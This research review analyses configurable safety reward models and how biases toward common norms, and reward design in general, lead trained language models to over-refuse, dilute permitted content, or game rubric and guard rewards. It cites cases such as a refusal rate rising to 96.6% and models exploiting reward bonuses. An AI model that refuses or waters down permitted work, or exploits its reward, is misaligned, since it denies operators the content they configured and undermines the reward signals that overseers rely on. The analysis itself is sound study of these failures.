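All four of the newer methods use language models to write or rewrite rules, or to label content under them. Those models have already been trained to follow certain norms. Jiang and colleagues suggest "conservative alignment" as one reason their generated guidelines sometimes strayed from the instructions. For example, a model trained to avoid harm might not write a rule that unconditionally permits instructions for fraud, and might add a condition such as allowing the subject only for education.

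Such a condition can produce a wrong label. If p⁻ permits discussion of fraud but excludes practical advice, a response with practical advice still breaks the rule, yet CSRM's labelling formula may label it "safe". Jiang and colleagues checked their strictness-ordered pairs with a statistical test but don't describe a similar test for p⁺ and p⁻. They acknowledge that generated rules can inherit the biases of the model that wrote them.

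Checking training examples with other models can worsen the shortage of examples in which rules conflict with common norms. SingGuard used one model to propose a rule and its intended verdict, then discarded the example or revised the rule if the verifying models found an inconsistency. If the verifying models share a bias against labeling harmful content acceptable, they will reject more of the examples in which a rule permits it. The remaining data would look very consistent despite the shortage.

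CoPE's data has a subtler weakness in how it was labelled. People drafted the policies, Claude 3 Opus reworded them, and a moderation tool based on GPT-4 labelled each text under both wordings. The researchers reviewed the texts whose two labels differed. This process, called Binocular Labeling, is good at finding ambiguous wording. But if the tool applied its own norms under both wordings, the labels matched, so nobody reviewed them.

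An example in *SingGuard* shows how such norms can affect a model's reading of a rule. The supplied policy has a risk category called "Wildlife in Aquatic or Semi-Aquatic Environments", and the image shows a rhinoceros near water. SingGuard's written reasoning mentions the match, but the model classifies the image as safe on the grounds that it is a neutral photograph. The verdict may be correct under the full rule, which the paper doesn't print, but an operator who listed this category as a risk might well have wanted the image flagged.

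CSRM's improvement on CoSApien and DynaBench shows that it learned more than the tendencies of its rule-writing model, since that model didn't write those policies. To measure the rule-writing model's remaining influence, researchers could train two versions of CSRM on the same conversations, one with generated permissions and one with human-written permissions, and compare them in an allow test. They could also count how many generated permissions pass the checks in each harm category. A shortage in categories such as terrorism would suggest that the rule-writing model's norms had shaped the data.

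### Deletion and permission tests before and after training

The published results for these methods mostly measure accuracy on whole benchmarks. Jiang and colleagues ran their deletion and permission tests only on the finished CSRM, so it isn't known whether configuration augmentation strengthened its response to either edit. CoPE's small policy edits are similar to deletions and permissions, but Chakrabarti and colleagues don't report separate scores for them. AdaGuard's developers don't report how often its verdict changed correctly between an original policy and its counterfactual. SingGuard's test comes closest to measuring these responses separately. It found a large gain in enforcing added rules and a smaller one, if any, in accepting content that no rule covers, which suggests that the two skills can develop unevenly.

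The missing comparison for CSRM would need little new training, because Jiang and colleagues could run both tests on four models they already have: the starting model, the two versions with parts of the training removed, and the finished model. A fifth version, trained with some categories dropped but none inserted, would show whether Llama Guard's older method teaches a model to respond to deletions better than CSRM's method does.

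## Training a language model on the configured reward

If a reward model scores content too low when the configuration allows it, a language model trained on its rewards will produce less of that content. Jiang and colleagues trained a language model on CSRM's rewards and got a better balance of safety and helpfulness than with two other reward models. Their experiment can't show how much of the difference came from residual bias.

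### How a low score leads to caution

Jiang and colleagues calculated the total reward in their experiment by multiplying the safety reward R by a helpfulness score H from a second reward model. In the imaginary example below, a game developer's configuration permits a bloody battle scene.

| Response | H | R without bias | R × H | R with bias | R × H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full scene | 5 | 0.98 | 4.90 | 0.60 | 3.00 |
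| Toned-down scene | 4 | 0.98 | 3.92 | 0.95 | 3.80 |
| Refusal | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The unbiased reward favours the full scene. The biased one favours the toned-down scene, so the trained model learns to dilute what the developer asked for. In general, the diluted response wins whenever

R_diluted / R_full > H_full / H_diluted.

A refusal outscores other responses less easily because it is so unhelpful. In this example, it would outscore the full scene only if the full scene's R fell below about 0.2.

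By this rule, CSRM's bias should do little harm when a configuration expressly permits the content, since its R for permitted violence is typically about 0.97. Deleting a prohibition is riskier, because CSRM still labelled 72% of the target answers unsafe after a deletion, which puts their R below about 0.5. A diluted response with an R near 1 would then get a higher reward unless the full response was at least twice as helpful. Jiang and colleagues didn't train a model under a configuration with a deleted rule, so this prediction is untested.

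### Refusals without any bias

Over-refusal, which means refusing requests that the rules allow, also has a simpler cause. A refusal rarely breaks a rule, so a model that refuses everything can earn nearly the maximum reward for safety.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes an experiment that trained Qwen3-4B with a reward of 1 when the guard model Qwen3Guard labelled its output safe and 0 otherwise. Qwen3-4B's refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. Most of these refusals were appropriate, since 2,000 of the 2,210 test prompts were harmful. But if the rate covers the whole test set, the model refused about 2,135 prompts, including at least 135 of the 210 harmless ones.

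The developers also tried a reward based on helpfulness, capped at −5 for refusals and −10 for unsafe output. The refusal rate fell to 5.3%. However, the stricter of two judges rated only 86.5% of the responses safe, compared with 99.7% under the first reward. Another remedy is to train on harmless prompts as well. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using one harmless prompt for every five harmful ones.

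A reward model that receives the policy doesn't necessarily prevent over-refusal. In *PolicyAlign*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained three language models with such a reward as a baseline for their own method. On XSTest, an over-refusal test where higher scores evidently mean fewer wrong refusals, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 94.4 to 82.0, and the other two models' scores fell by 10 to 13 points. But fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on examples of safe responses, with no reward model, also lowered its score, to 81.6. The drop may therefore come more from safety training in general than from the reward model.

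### Two ways of training on CSRM's reward

Jiang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct to follow CoSApien policies that CSRM hadn't seen in training. CoSApien has only 40 prompts per policy, so they had another language model write 2,000 more for each and selected 1,024 of them. They compared CSRM, Llama Guard 3 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as sources for R.

Their first method, Reward Distillation, starts with 100 responses to each prompt from the untrained model. The researchers ranked these by R × H, took the top five and the bottom five, and paired them at random. For a better response y⁺ and a worse one y⁻, training minimises

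( log [R⁺H⁺ / (R⁻H⁻)] − β log [π(y⁺)π₀(y⁻) / (π(y⁻)π₀(y⁺))] )²,

where π₀ is the original model, π is the model in training and β is a constant. With β = 1, a response with twice the reward should become twice as likely relative to the other as it was originally. The logarithm requires positive numbers, so R must be the probability of "safe" here and not the log-odds.

The second method, REINFORCE++, generates new responses throughout training, eight per prompt. It lowers each response's reward by a penalty for moving too far from the original model, then compares the result with the batch average. Responses above the average become more likely and those below it less likely. Because the responses keep changing, the model can discover ways to exploit the reward that were absent from its original responses.

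### The CoSA score

*Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2024) introduced both CoSApien and the CoSA score, which combines safety and helpfulness. The score multiplies each response's helpfulness, rated from 0 to 1, by +1 if the response follows the policy or −1 if it violates it. A helpful violation therefore lowers the score, while a completely unhelpful refusal adds nothing.

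Jiang and colleagues say they follow this method, but their numbers don't fit it. Under the Arab book publisher's policy, the untrained Mistral had a safety rate of 0.560, an average helpfulness of 4.915 and a CoSA score of 2.720. If the maximum helpfulness is 5, acceptable responses can contribute at most 0.560 × 5 = 2.80. Subtracting the helpfulness of the other 44% of responses would leave far less than 2.720. Violations evidently count as 0 instead, so a violation lowers the score no more than a useless refusal does.

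A version of the original score is easy to recover. Average helpfulness is the contribution of acceptable responses plus that of violations, and Jiang and colleagues' CoSA score is the first part alone. Therefore

signed score = 2 × CoSA − average helpfulness.

### Results with REINFORCE++

The table shows three of the policies. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Policy | Source of R | Safety | Helpfulness | CoSA | Signed score |
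|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game developer | Before training | 0.525 | 4.500 | 2.225 | −0.05 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.869 | 3.590 | 3.096 | 2.60 |
| | CSRM | 0.797 | 4.719 | 3.710 | 2.70 |
| Arab book publisher | Before training | 0.560 | 4.915 | 2.720 | 0.53 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.916 | 3.800 | 3.475 | 3.15 |
| | CSRM | 0.766 | 4.750 | 3.603 | 2.46 |
| Public prosecutor | Before training | 0.810 | 4.410 | 3.555 | 2.70 |
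| | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.941 | 4.115 | 3.900 | 3.69 |
| | CSRM | 0.850 | 4.893 | 4.168 | 3.44 |

CSRM had the highest CoSA score under every policy, including the two not shown. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the reward, the trained models broke the rules less often but were less helpful.

The signed score reverses the models' ranking for the publisher and the prosecutor. For the publisher, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ranks higher once the penalty for a violation reaches only about 16% of the response's helpfulness. A children's publisher that can't print any reference to alcohol might well prefer a model that breaks the rules in 8% of responses to one that breaks them in 23%.

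Llama Guard 3 responds little to its configuration, and many of the publisher's rules forbid things that common norms allow. Training a language model on its reward raised safety under the publisher's policy only from 0.560 to 0.622.

### Whether the baseline was too cautious

Jiang and colleagues interpret the lower helpfulness with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as excess caution. The game developer's results fit this interpretation well. Dividing the CoSA score by the safety rate gives the average helpfulness of acceptable responses, which was 3.56 with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 4.66 with CSRM. Responses could evidently be more helpful and still follow the policy. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's tendency to flag too many responses would also teach a model to be cautious.

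But they don't report how often the trained models refused, and vague or repetitive answers would lower helpfulness too. The scale of R also matters. R and R² rank responses by safety in the same order, but R² × H gives safety more weight, so a reward can make a model more cautious without any bias toward common norms. Jiang and colleagues partly address this by rescaling CSRM's log-odds under the publisher's policy. They report that CSRM offered a better trade-off than the other rewards throughout the range.

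The Reward Distillation results fit less well with a simple contrast between a cautious baseline and a balanced CSRM. Under the game developer's policy, the model trained with CSRM had a safety rate of 0.975, but its helpfulness fell from 4.500 before training to 3.675. The figures with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were similar, at 0.940 and 3.565. The same reward model therefore produced a much less helpful model with Reward Distillation than with the other training method.

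One of the printed examples is doubtful as well. The model trained on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's reward declined a request for Mandarin phrases that could cause offence. Jiang and colleagues call this an overreaction, but the language-learning company's policy prohibits "the use of profanity, slurs, or any abusive language", so declining is defensible. The CSRM-trained model provided a list, but most of its entries just extend the same insult.

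The sample is also small. If each of the 40 prompts counts as one observation, the standard error of the difference in safety under the game developer's policy is about 0.08, slightly more than the difference (0.072). The gap in helpfulness is more than one point and less likely to be due to chance, although Jiang and colleagues report no repeat training runs.

### XSTest and OR-Bench

Jiang and colleagues also tested the reward models on XSTest and OR-Bench, two benchmarks for over-refusal that include harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Because both benchmarks contain only prompts and CSRM scores responses, the researchers made up a response consisting of "Sure." followed by the prompt. They used a configuration that treats complying with a harmful prompt as unsafe. The table gives F1 scores.

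| Model | OR-Bench | XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| CSRM | 0.831 | 0.941 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.784 | 0.836 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 0.644 | 0.831 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.630 | 0.905 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 0.469 | 0.918 |

CSRM was the best at separating harmful prompts from harmless ones, and it beat Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by a large margin on OR-Bench. This makes it less likely to penalise a helpful answer to an innocent question. But the configuration agrees with common norms, so a reward model that ignored it could also score well. The test also doesn't measure refusals by a trained language model. Jiang and colleagues could have measured those by running the trained Mistral models on the same prompts, as Wu and colleagues did with their own trained models on XSTest.

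### Errors in the published results

Jiang and colleagues describe training toward four policies in their text, but their table lists five. With REINFORCE++ and Llama Guard 3, the results for the game developer and the language-learning company are identical to three decimal places in all three columns (0.709, 4.481 and 3.134). Two separate training runs are very unlikely to produce identical results, so one row is probably a copying error. The comparison with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct doesn't depend on either row.

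Some of the other figures are impossible if the maximum helpfulness score is 5. With Reward Distillation and CSRM, the language-learning company's model had a safety rate of 0.990 and a helpfulness of 3.990. The 1% of responses that broke the rules could lower the CoSA score by at most 0.05, to 3.94, but the reported score is 3.650. Six of the 15 Reward Distillation rows fail this check, mostly by small amounts, while all 15 REINFORCE++ rows pass.

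Jiang and colleagues also don't name the helpfulness model used in training or the grader used in evaluation. If the two models were the same or closely related, the helpfulness scores could partly reflect training to score well with that grader.

### An experiment that varies only the bias

CSRM and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct differ in calibration, accuracy and reward scale as well as in residual bias. To isolate the bias's effect, researchers would need to change only the bias. No published experiment appears to do this for bias toward common norms.

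Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, come closest. They trained Qwen3-4B on a judge's score plus a fixed bonus for an irrelevant feature, such as particular words or self-praise. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings. On HealthBench, training without a bonus raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

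The model exploited a bonus sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to occur in good responses. Caution may be such a feature, because many configurations forbid much of what common norms condemn. If so, the model would start exploiting a bonus for caution early in training, but Wang and colleagues tested only biases of style and format.

*BiasReducer* (2026) describes a related design, which trains language models on a reward model before and after an edit that reduces its biases. A similar experiment on residual bias could start with a reward model that follows its configuration closely and add an adjustable penalty:

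R_λ = σ(L − λn),

where L is the log-odds of "safe", and n is 1 if the response contains content that the configuration permits but common norms condemn, and 0 otherwise. With L = 4, R is 0.98 when λ is 0, 0.88 when λ is 2 and 0.50 when λ is 4. Multiplied by helpfulness, a small penalty might therefore have little effect and a larger one a great deal. Researchers would train one model for each value of λ and measure how often it refuses or dilutes permitted content, as well as how often it violates the remaining rules.

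### Gaps between a rule's wording and its intent

A language model can also learn to exploit a reward model that applies every rule exactly as written. A game developer that bans severed limbs probably doesn't want a detailed description of a body crushed by a machine either, but the rule allows it. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study this kind of exploitation.

The example for the Arab publisher shows how hard it can be to judge compliance. When asked for a story about teenagers having fun in a bar, the CSRM-trained model wrote one in which they are served juice and mocktails "just as delicious as their alcoholic counterparts". That arguably respects the rule's purpose, but the full policy bans any reference to alcoholic drinks or to places that serve them.

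*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) studied the problem with medical and scientific rubrics. Even with a strong judge providing the reward, the trained model scored higher on the rubric but got worse overall. Judges that saw the medical rubrics preferred the trained model to the original on 85.8% of prompts, while judges that didn't see them preferred the original on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, relevant and concise. This may be because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something. Safety configurations mostly list things to avoid, so training on them might instead produce evasive answers or close substitutes for the forbidden content. No comparable study of safety configurations appears to exist.

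Such a study would need a carefully chosen grader. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures exploitation by comparing the training judge's scores with those of a stronger judge from another model family, and looks for a gap that widens during training. If both judges are biased toward common norms, they may both reward the model for becoming more cautious, and the gap might not widen. It would be better to use graders who know the purpose of each rule, or at least a judge model that has passed an allow test on the same rules.
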